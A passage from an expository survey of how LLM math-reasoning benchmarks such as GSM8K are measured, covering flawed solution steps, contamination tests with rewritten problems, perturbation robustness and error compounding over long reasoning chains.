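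These rates are weak evidence for distinct skills. Each sentence is scored by the result of its whole solution, so a correct sentence counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake later. The clusters are also small. The one at 0% has 11 sentences on the narrow topic of topping combinations, so they may come from just a few problems. If they all came from one, the 0% would mean a single wrong answer, which had a 15% chance on any problem. Parupudi's significance test compares numbers of sentences, so it overstates the evidence if several come from the same solution. With more than 170 clusters to test, some would also cross the usual 5% threshold by chance.

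In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence of a weak region by testing models on many versions of the same problem. They ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort on nine GSM8K templates, with about 100,000 versions of each. For each version, they took the majority answer from several attempts, which filtered out most random slips.

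In one template, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. When that fraction was 2/7, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly got the multiplication wrong, in one printed example giving 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24. This fraction accounted for about 82% of the model's failures on the template. Kim and colleagues found similar concentrations for the other two models, with a single value involved in 86% and 81% of failures on a template. These are their most striking examples, and on some templates the failures were more evenly spread.

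The models' overall failure rates were often far below 1%. On another template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen on 0.061%, a difference that a test of 1,319 problems could not detect. GSM8K has only one version of each problem, so it would usually miss a fault that depends on a particular number. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation needed to measure such rare failures, in one case by a factor of 156, by testing failure-prone values more often and correcting the average for the uneven sampling.

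### Correct answers with invalid steps

Even a score broken down into cells doesn't show whether the model reached its correct answers by valid steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measures this on GSM8K with a "trace error rate", the share of correct answers whose written solution, or trace, contains at least one wrong step. These errors are harder to filter out than those that lead to a wrong answer.

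The program-checked figure of 31.6% from Puduppully and colleagues is a share of this kind. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on iGSM problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions with no unnecessary steps, and tested it on problems of up to 23 operations, with 4,096 problems at each length. To count as valid, a solution had to define every quantity before using it, calculate each one from the right inputs, contain no arithmetic errors and end with the requested quantity.

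| Operations | Correct answers | With an invalid solution | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

When the team retrained the model, the share stayed at about 30% at the greatest length, even though accuracy differed by ten points between two runs. None of the 750 invalid solutions had an arithmetic error as its recorded fault. The program rejected 366 of them based on their text alone, usually because it couldn't parse them. The other 384 failed only when compared with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity.

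In 377 solutions, a step used the wrong input but the final answer was still right. In 234, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result anyway. In 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end but the answer matched, and in 4 the model never used the wrong value again.

Some of these coincidences come from the small range of numbers in iGSM, which makes equal values and zeros common. Ordinary word problems have a wider range of numbers and few multiplications by zero, so fewer wrong steps would cancel out. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% is more informative than the final figure, because the arithmetic follows the same rules at every length. Correct answers became less reliable evidence of a valid solution as the problems grew longer than those in training.

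### Whether an invalid solution means faulty reasoning

The reasoning behind an answer may be sound even when the written solution is invalid, because a language model also computes internally and its text need not record that computation. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on problems paired with the solutions to different problems. It never wrote a valid solution, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations. A model trained to give only the answer reached 88%. Many of these problems therefore didn't require valid written steps.

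The 82% is itself an average with a weak region. Nearly half the test problems had four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. It solved 20% of the problems with 15 operations, little better than the roughly 15% it would have scored by always answering zero.

Written steps matter more on long problems. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on valid solutions got 98.8% right, but the one that gave only answers got 24.7%. When a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, an error in them is more likely to be an error in the reasoning.

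Even then, the inference is uncertain. In another experiment, the team scrambled the first 10% of the sentences in each training solution. The resulting model never wrote a valid solution but was about as accurate as the original at every length. A model trained with 30% scrambled still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model that gave only answers. A passage that no reader can follow may still help the model calculate. Puduppully and colleagues make no claim about whether the text faithfully records the model's reasoning, but their results show that a student or auditor who relies on the written steps may be following a wrong derivation even when the answer is correct.

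Estimates for other models depend heavily on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports flawed reasoning in 44% to 63% of correct GSM8K answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three AI judges scored each step as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. If every other step scores 1, a single step scored 0 makes a four-step solution flawed (0.75) but not a six-step solution (0.83). The percentages therefore depend on the threshold and the judges as well as the models.

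Two models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in the quality of their reasoning steps. Palandye and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with different rewards. One version scored 63.7% on GSM8K and another 61.1%. In a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the first version's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 60% of the second's.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines stronger models on harder problems, using solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error. This count is uncertain because physicists and AI models labelled the solutions separately and agreed on whether there was an error in only 79% of the cases they both covered. The lead author decided the labels for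 16 of the 24.

Yeadon and colleagues count any false claim as an error, even one the model makes while exploring an approach it later drops. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about supplied texts, also includes solutions in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The final argument in such a solution may be sound despite the wrong step.

On GSM8K, leading models probably make errors in fewer than 16% of the solutions that reach a correct answer. *ProcessBench* (2024), which used human annotators, found that such errors were more common on harder problems. They appeared in 32.2% of solutions with correct answers on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and in 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH.

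## What happens when test problems are rewritten

A model that saw the test problems in training may answer them correctly without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. Testers can check for this by writing new problems of equal difficulty or changing the details of the old ones. If the model can solve problems of that kind, its accuracy should barely change. In several experiments since 2024, accuracy fell, in one case by more than 60 points. Later work traced part of these drops to ambiguous wording, larger numbers and chance.

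### A new test in the style of GSM8K

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues hired people to write new problems for a test called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the team removed 170 problems to bring the two distributions closer together, leaving 1,205.

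A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K points to contamination only if the two tests are equally hard. Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.4 on GSM1k and 4.1 on GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested two older models that could not have seen GSM8K, but this check adds little because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

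The team ran 63 models on both tests. The table shows some of the largest drops and the results for several leading models of the time.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
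| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Of the 63 models, 17 scored lower on the new problems by more than 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone would produce only one or two such drops. Some models had therefore gained from the publication of GSM8K, but by at most eight points, and the leading models showed no sign of a gain. GPT-4o could still have gained up to two points, since the standard error of its difference is about one point.

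To look for signs of memorization, Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen. Models that assigned the test set a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test set a high probability, but their accuracy barely dropped. Math-Shepherd assigned it a fairly low probability and dropped by 7.2 points. The team suggests that developers can also overfit to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble it or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

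Even the models with large drops in accuracy could solve new problems. Math-Shepherd got three quarters of them right, which a model that had only memorized answers could not do.

These results cover only models available up to July 2024, so they cannot rule out contamination in later models. GSM1k is no longer a reliable test for it, because Scale AI committed to publishing the problems by June 2025.

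### Templates with new names and numbers

Writing a new test by hand takes a lot of work and gives only one version of each problem. Earlier tests modified GSM8K problems instead. GSM-IC (2023) inserts irrelevant sentences, and GSM-Plus (2024) applies eight types of change. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted many versions of each problem, with control over their difficulty. To build GSM-Symbolic, they picked 100 GSM8K test problems at random, turned each into a template and generated 50 variants per template. This gave 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem.

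The team used a program to check that each template reproduced the original answer, and manually reviewed ten variants of each template. If fewer than two models solved a variant, someone reviewed it again. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before each question.

Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Gaps of this size are normal for 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 random draws are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13.5 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues see the gaps as a sign of fragile reasoning because the sets differ only in names and numbers, but a solver with a steady error rate would produce the same spread. The variation therefore adds little to Gemma's average score, which already shows that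 it fails on about a fifth of the problems.

The drop in the average is more informative. Gemma scored 87.0% on the 100 original problems and 79.1% on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the model's scores on the variants, or above them all. Mirzadeh and colleagues name contamination as one possible explanation. As on GSM1k, the scores of some stronger models hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%.

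The team's significance test makes these drops look more certain than they are. It treats the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 others, although the original score comes from a single version of 100 problems. The same test rates o1-mini's rise from 93.0% to 94.5% as highly significant, which, taken at face value, would mean that o1-mini is reliably better at new problems than at the originals.

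The team varied names and numbers separately to find out which changes mattered. Gemma scored 88.6% with only the names changed, slightly above its original result. It scored 83.1% with only the numbers changed and 79.1% with both changed. Most of the other models in the comparison showed a similar pattern. A model that had memorized the exact wording should also score lower with new names, so this result suggests that the numbers mattered more.

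Mirzadeh and colleagues considered whether the arithmetic had become harder. They extracted the calculations from Gemma's written solutions, found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic, and concluded that arithmetic was not the main problem. The small difference per calculation compounds over a whole solution. With four calculations and independent errors, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Calculation errors could therefore explain about two of Gemma's eight lost points.

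### Added clauses and irrelevant remarks

GSM-Symbolic also has versions that add one clause (P1) or two clauses (P2) to each problem, so solving it usually takes more steps. Another version, NoOp, adds a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The earlier phone-call problem is an example of P1 and P2, and Oliver's five small kiwis come from NoOp. The table gives accuracy in percent.

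| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | P1 | P2 | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

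Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy falls faster with each added clause, and take this as support for their hypothesis that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. But even a solver with a sound method gets fewer long problems right, and the first added clause takes the phone-call example from four operations to seven. If a solver gets 79.1% of four-operation problems right and makes independent errors, it should get about 66% of seven-operation problems right, close to Gemma's 68.1% on P1. The discount clause brings the total to about nine, and the same calculation then gives 59%. Gemma's 41.8% on P2 is well below that, although these operation counts come from one problem, which can't represent all 100 templates. o1-preview did no worse on P2 than on the shorter problems.

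The NoOp results attracted the most attention because every model in the table lost at least 15 points, and Phi-3-mini lost about 66. Some of the errors are hard to defend. In one problem, the task is to calculate what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given what they "now cost" and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. Last year's prices are irrelevant, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

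Other items are less clear. In one, a café charges $9 for a loaf of sourdough and $3 for a muffin. The solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to donate three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is 90 − 30 = $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating a loaf does not change what it cost, but a reader could reasonably assume that the condition is meant to affect the answer.

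Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models with better examples. They first showed each model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark. This barely changed Llama 3 8B's accuracy (18.6% to 19.6%), but an older model, Mistral 7B, improved from 16.2% to 62.5%. They then showed eight problems with irrelevant remarks, and solutions that ignored them. With these examples, Phi-3-medium's accuracy fell from 29.4% to 22.6%. The examples made it clear that such remarks don't count, so they should have helped if models only failed because they could not tell what the question intended.

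### A statistical re-examination

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeats the comparison between the 100 original problems and their variants for 20 of the 25 models, all with open weights (parameters that anyone can download) and at most 27 billion parameters. It differs mainly in its statistics. The 50 variants of an easy problem are nearly all easy, so 5,000 answers to variants of 100 problems carry much less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated problems.

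The team dealt with this by fitting a mixed model, a type of regression that gives every question its own baseline difficulty:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + u_q + b × v

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The term a sets the general level, and u_q is how much easier or harder question q is than average. In the last term, v is 0 for the original version of a question and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of rewriting. To estimate the uncertainty in b, the team refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of questions together with all their variants.

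The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, e^b. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.33, so rewriting cut the odds of a correct answer to a third. On a question the model solves 90% of the time, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 3:1 and accuracy falls to 75%. On one it solves 99% of the time, the same odds ratio lowers accuracy only to 97%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.79.

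Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant change. It scored 60.0% on the original problems and 39.7% on the variants.

The other models may still have been affected. Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by 7.1 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant because 100 original problems are too few to measure a change of that size reliably. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average change was −5.3 points. This would be very unlikely if each model were independently as likely to improve as to do worse. But the models all took the same 100 original problems, so the declines could have a common cause, such as contamination or originals that happen to be slightly easier than their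 variants.

The team found evidence that the original problems were easier. The whole numbers in the variants tend to be larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range did not grow significantly. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

To estimate how much number size mattered, the team added up the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers in each problem. The sum is 3.6 for the pencil problem, with its 6, 12 and 50, and 9.7 for the version with 648, 144 and 50,735. The team added this sum to the regression for the eight models with a significant change. Larger numbers were associated with more errors in four of them. After this correction, the effect of rewriting stayed significant in four of the eight: phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

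Further tests suggest that the causes differ from model to model. When phi-2 wrote Python code and left the calculation to an interpreter, its drop disappeared (66.6% on the variants against 63.0% on the originals), suggesting that weak arithmetic was the cause. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original style of worked examples, and number size did not explain it. The only explanation the team found for these two was patterns learned from the training data. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer at all when the worked examples followed a new format. The team acknowledges that these explanations are guesses based on the models' answers, and nobody has checked them against the models' internal workings.

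The rerun also shows how much such scores depend on technical details. The team tried to copy the original study's set-up, but its results differed from that study's by up to 22 points on the original problems and 27 on the variants. Newer model versions or small differences in the prompt may be responsible. The original study's table may also contain a mistake, since it lists the same GSM-Symbolic score (74.6%) for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, even though their scores on the original problems are 61% and 74%.

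This re-examination weakens the claim that changing names and numbers lowers nearly all models' performance. It doesn't cover the added clauses or the irrelevant remarks, so the large NoOp drops need a separate explanation. It also includes no frontier model from 2024 or later.

### Were the irrelevant remarks irrelevant?

A replication from March 2026 tested whether the NoOp drop came from ambiguous remarks. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 created new ones by adding a remark to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, following the three examples in the original paper. Of these, 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver could take each remark into account, and rated only 117 of the 945 remarks (12%) as irrelevant.

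One remark that passed was about a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the order was smaller. One that failed was that the same bags had held 8 kg each last season, which gives the solver two possible weights.

The replication tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered problems, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 filtered problems, accuracy with the remarks was at most two points lower than without them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o is the most useful case because it was also in the original experiment, and it failed often when the remarks were ambiguous but hardly ever when they were clear.

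This is good evidence that ambiguity causes much of the drop, but it has several weaknesses:

- A language model wrote the remarks, and they may be easier to ignore than those in the original NoOp set. The similar drop on the unfiltered problems makes this less likely but does not rule it out.
- The judgement of what counts as irrelevant is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 also rated the remarks and accepted 36% of them. The agreement between the two auditors was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
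- A model did the filtering, so it may have removed the remarks that confuse models most, including some that would not confuse a person.
- With 117 problems and an accuracy of around 95%, the margin of error is about four points either way, and larger if the problems share templates. A real drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, so the disagreement between the auditors matters less than the possible bias in the filtering. Checking for this bias would require people to judge the remarks without knowing how the models had answered, which nobody has yet done.

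GPT-4o's 32-point drop in the original experiment is far outside the margin of error. For this model, most of the NoOp effect probably reflects how it interprets ambiguous remarks. It is unclear whether the same is true of the small open models of 2024, because the replication did not include them. It also did not repeat the experiment in which examples of ignored remarks failed to help.

### New numbers from an automated pipeline

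Work from 2026 still finds large drops in some models. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers and avoided large ones, which should remove the main objection to GSM-Symbolic. They also replaced the hand-made templates with an automated procedure.

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A language model first writes the solution as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program confirms that it gives the known answer of 72. The model then proposes new values, here 30 clips and a fifth as many, and the program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the model lists the phrases that need to change, and the program replaces only those phrases.

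The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B) dropped by between 12.2 and 25.8 points on the rewritten GSM8K problems. Accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98% on MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter, more regular word problems. Barker and colleagues conclude that GSM8K scores can overstate how reliably a model does arithmetic without tools.

The size of the drop is surprising. In the repeated tests by Kim and colleagues described earlier, the smaller gpt-oss-20b failed on far fewer than 1% of the versions of some GSM8K templates, even at low reasoning effort. Those tests covered few templates and filtered out most random slips, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the difference is a reason to check whether some of the rewritten problems were faulty.

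Automated checks can miss errors in rewritten problems. If a text first mentions chairs for "two people each" and later repeats the number in different words, the procedure has to change both places. If it misses one, the text no longer matches the new answer, and a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Barker and colleagues check for such errors, but describe their checks as practical filters, not proof that every problem is valid. Faulty problems would lower all three models' scores. They would also be more common in GSM8K than in shorter, more simply worded problems, so they would produce the same contrast between the datasets as fragile reasoning. A person could tell the two explanations apart by reading a sample of the failed problems.

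The choice of problems may also have inflated the drop. The procedure started from 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. The test set has 1,319 problems, so at least 566 must have come from the training set. A model may do better on problems it was trained on than on new versions of them, but that gap is weak evidence of how it would score on the test set.

### Scrambled text

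*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) avoids the risk of faulty problems by changing only how the text appears. A program applies 14 types of change to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Some changes reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word, and others write the text into a grid in a zigzag or mix it with a second problem. The program can undo each change exactly, so the answer stays the same. The prompt explains the rule and asks the model to restore the text before solving the problem.

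Of the eight models tested, the three proprietary ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) handled the rewritten problems well. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average accuracy drops of up to 55% and a complete loss of accuracy on some types of change.

Neither ambiguity nor number size explains these drops, but they reflect both how well a model restores the text and how well it solves the problem. A model may fail to restore the text of a problem it could otherwise solve. Language models process tokens rather than single letters, so reversed letters are harder for them than for a person with pencil and paper. Restoring the text also uses some of the 32,000 tokens allowed for each response, which leaves fewer for the mathematics.

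Golikov and colleagues tested the mathematics without the decoding by giving models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open-weight models and Claude Opus 4.6 were less accurate than when they solved that problem alone, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. Responses that reached the token limit counted as correct, so running out of tokens can't explain the drop. The team attributes it to interference from the model's own earlier reasoning, which stays in its context. The results fit this explanation but don't show the mechanism, and a model might also put less work into each problem when it has several to solve.

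### How much change a model tolerates

Most of these experiments apply a change at one strength and report one drop in accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) increased the strength in steps. A language model generated versions of the same 100 problems used in GSM-Symbolic, with seven types of change at five levels each. Automated checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 versions.

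Six of the seven types of rewrite should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background text and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question impossible to answer, so the right response is to say so. For the first five types, the level depends on how much of the text changed, measured character by character, not on how much change the generator was asked to make.

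This design makes it possible to locate a breaking point, the level at which accuracy falls below a stated fraction of the model's baseline. Golsefid's term is "collapse point", and the fraction is 80%:

breaking point = the lowest level k with accuracy(k) < 0.8 × accuracy(0)

At Level 0, the problems are unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98.0% of them, so its threshold is 78.4%. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini solved 72.3%, which puts its threshold at 57.8%. The relative threshold makes models of different ability comparable. The table shows each model's breaking point, with a dash where accuracy stayed above the threshold at all five levels.

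| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background text | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

No model broke under paraphrasing or new formatting. Irrelevant sentences broke only GPT-4o mini, at the lowest of five levels, while the weaker Phi-4-mini withstood all five. A single figure for the overall drop would not show this difference. All four models broke when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task, although the two stronger ones broke only at the highest level.

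The five levels of unanswerable questions are different kinds of question rather than degrees of severity, so their results need to be read differently. The models identified missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When the premise was impossible, three of the four detected the problem only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise tended to calculate an answer, while Phi-4-mini detected it 47% of the time. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, scored these responses, and Golsefid did not check its scores against human ratings.

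A breaking point also discards information. A model whose accuracy falls to 81% of its baseline has none, and one that falls to 79% does. Golsefid therefore reports a second measure, stability, which is an accuracy that gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = Σ (cᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ sᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sᵢ is the share of the text that changed. A problem with 40% of its text changed counts four times as much as one with 10%. On problems with extra background text, GPT-4o mini's stability was 0.65, below its baseline accuracy of 0.89, while Phi-4-mini's was 0.78, above its baseline of 0.72.

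Some of the differences between models may come from how they answered. GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their steps, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash returned only the final answer. None of the four is a leading model today, so their breaking points mainly serve to demonstrate the method. The pattern for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still agrees with the NoOp replication. Neither model broke when automated checks had confirmed that the added sentences were irrelevant.

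### What a remaining drop shows

A published score overstates how well a model solves a type of problem if accuracy still drops on rewritten problems of equal difficulty after the tester has removed ambiguous problems, kept the numbers at their original size and allowed for sampling error. The drop may come from contamination, training on very similar problems or sensitivity to a particular wording or format. Further tests can narrow down the cause, as the Python prompts did for phi-2.

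Few of the results so far meet all three conditions. GSM1k comes closest, with matched answer sizes, independent solutions and enough problems to detect a drop of a few points. It found real drops in some 2024 models but none in the leading ones. The phi-2 result on GSM-Symbolic holds after the statistical correction, but arithmetic accounts for at least part of it. The drops from automated remapping are larger and more recent, but people have not checked whether the remapped problems are valid.

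The number of problems needed is a serious obstacle to testing current models. A tester who compares two separate sets needs about 1,500 unrelated problems in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 97% to 95%. Comparing the original and rewritten versions of each problem can reduce this number, but generating more variants of the same 100 problems helps much less.

A drop in accuracy on rewritten problems, if well controlled, shows that some of a model's correct answers depended on features that should not matter. The model may still be able to reason, and it may still solve most of the new problems, as Math-Shepherd did on GSM1k. Similarly, the absence of a drop shows only that the model can handle rewritten problems of the same difficulty. GPT-4o was as accurate with new names and numbers as on the original problems, but its accuracy fell seven points when the problems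 also had two more clauses.

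## What happens when the chain of reasoning gets longer

Even a model with a sound method loses some accuracy on long problems, so only an unusually large drop points to a further weakness. To judge whether a drop is unusually large, a tester needs an estimate of how fast errors should build up.

### A fixed error rate per step

The simplest estimate assumes that a solution has n steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the answer. Then

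accuracy = pⁿ

and accuracy falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

A model that solves 97% of three-step problems has a per-step accuracy of about 0.990, which predicts that it will solve 60% of 50-step problems. A model that solves 99% has a per-step accuracy of about 0.997, which predicts 85%. The two-point gap grows to about 24 points. If the scores come from GSM8K, both predictions are probably too low, because some correct answers were marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

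### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every mistake as final, but models that write out long chains of reasoning often check and repair their own steps. If a model with p = 0.99 repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate drops to 0.5% per step, and its accuracy at 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%.

Errors also cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the problems and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it solves 57% of the 100-step problems, not the 37% given by 0.99¹⁰⁰, because all its errors fall on the same half. Such clustering makes accuracy fall more slowly than pⁿ. Accuracy falls faster than pⁿ if each step becomes less reliable as the problem grows, for example because the model has more quantities to keep apart.

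Steps differ in difficulty too. A solution with 49 easy steps at 99.9% and one hard step at 60% succeeds 57% of the time, close to the 61% for 50 equal steps at 99%. Adding 50 more easy steps lowers the first figure only to 54%, whereas doubling the number of equal steps lowers the second to 37%. A tester has to measure accuracy at several lengths to tell these cases apart.

### The accuracy law

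Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose the same relationship under the name "accuracy law":

accuracy = exp(−λκ)

Here κ is the complexity of a question, meaning the fewest elementary steps needed to solve it on an idealized computer, and λ is the model's decay rate. With λ = −ln(p), the law is identical to pⁿ. The team presents the law as a hypothesis about an optimal reasoning model and then asks how closely existing models follow it. Since κ is usually impossible to compute, they tested two consequences of the law on ten open models.

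One consequence is that accuracy should never rise with the number of steps. The team wrote 40 questions and made 30 versions of each. Version N repeats an operation, such as updating a small matrix, N times. Accuracy fell steadily in all ten models, and the rank correlation between the number of steps and the logarithm of accuracy ranged from −0.87 to −0.98. But rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so a straight-line decline would give the same value as an exponential one.

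The law also implies that a model's accuracy on two independent questions in one prompt should be the product of its accuracies on each. The team joined MATH-500 questions into 250 pairs and measured how far the logarithm of accuracy deviated from this prediction, relative to the size of the prediction. A perfect match would score 0. The models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, so the team concluded that the models don't follow the product rule.

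Much of this deviation could be noise, because the team estimated each accuracy from only eight attempts. A model that followed the rule exactly would still score roughly 0.7 if it solved each question 80% of the time, and roughly 1.1 at 95%. The lower values are no evidence against the rule. The higher values suggest a real deviation, but the measure ignores its direction, so it can't show whether the pairs were harder or easier than predicted.

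### Chained GSM8K problems

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined GSM8K problems in pairs so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the first question asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland. The second uses that answer, 6, as the volume of Peter's locker and asks for the volume of Timothy's, which is eight times as big. A model has to answer 6 and then 48.

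If a model solves a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second questions when each is asked separately, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. A model that scores 92% on each set should therefore solve about 85% of the pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each model in four pairs of related models fell below the score predicted this way on 1,200 chained problems.

| Family | Larger or more expensive model | Smaller or cheaper model |
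|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 1.1 | GPT-4o mini: 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro: 5.8 | Flash: 11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B: 4.9 | 8B: 27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B: 18 | 9B: 37.3 |

GPT-4o behaved almost exactly as the product rule predicts. GPT-4o mini, which nearly matches it on GSM8K, did not.

Contamination is an unlikely cause, because most models were about as accurate on the second questions with their new numbers as on the originals. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models made more mistakes on the first question when the second one followed it in the prompt, often by missing a detail such as "each" or "per month". Some also failed on the second question after answering the first correctly, although they could solve it by itself. For the four models the team checked, an unrelated first question did little harm, so the difficulty came mainly from having to use an earlier result.

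Training on GSM8K-style problems can widen the gap. When the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on the GSM8K training set, accuracy on both GSM8K and the chained problems rose for the first 100 training steps. By 400 steps, the GSM8K score had risen further, but accuracy on the chained problems had dropped. Choosing between these two versions by GSM8K score alone would therefore have favored the one that was worse at chained problems.

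### Deeper and wider proofs

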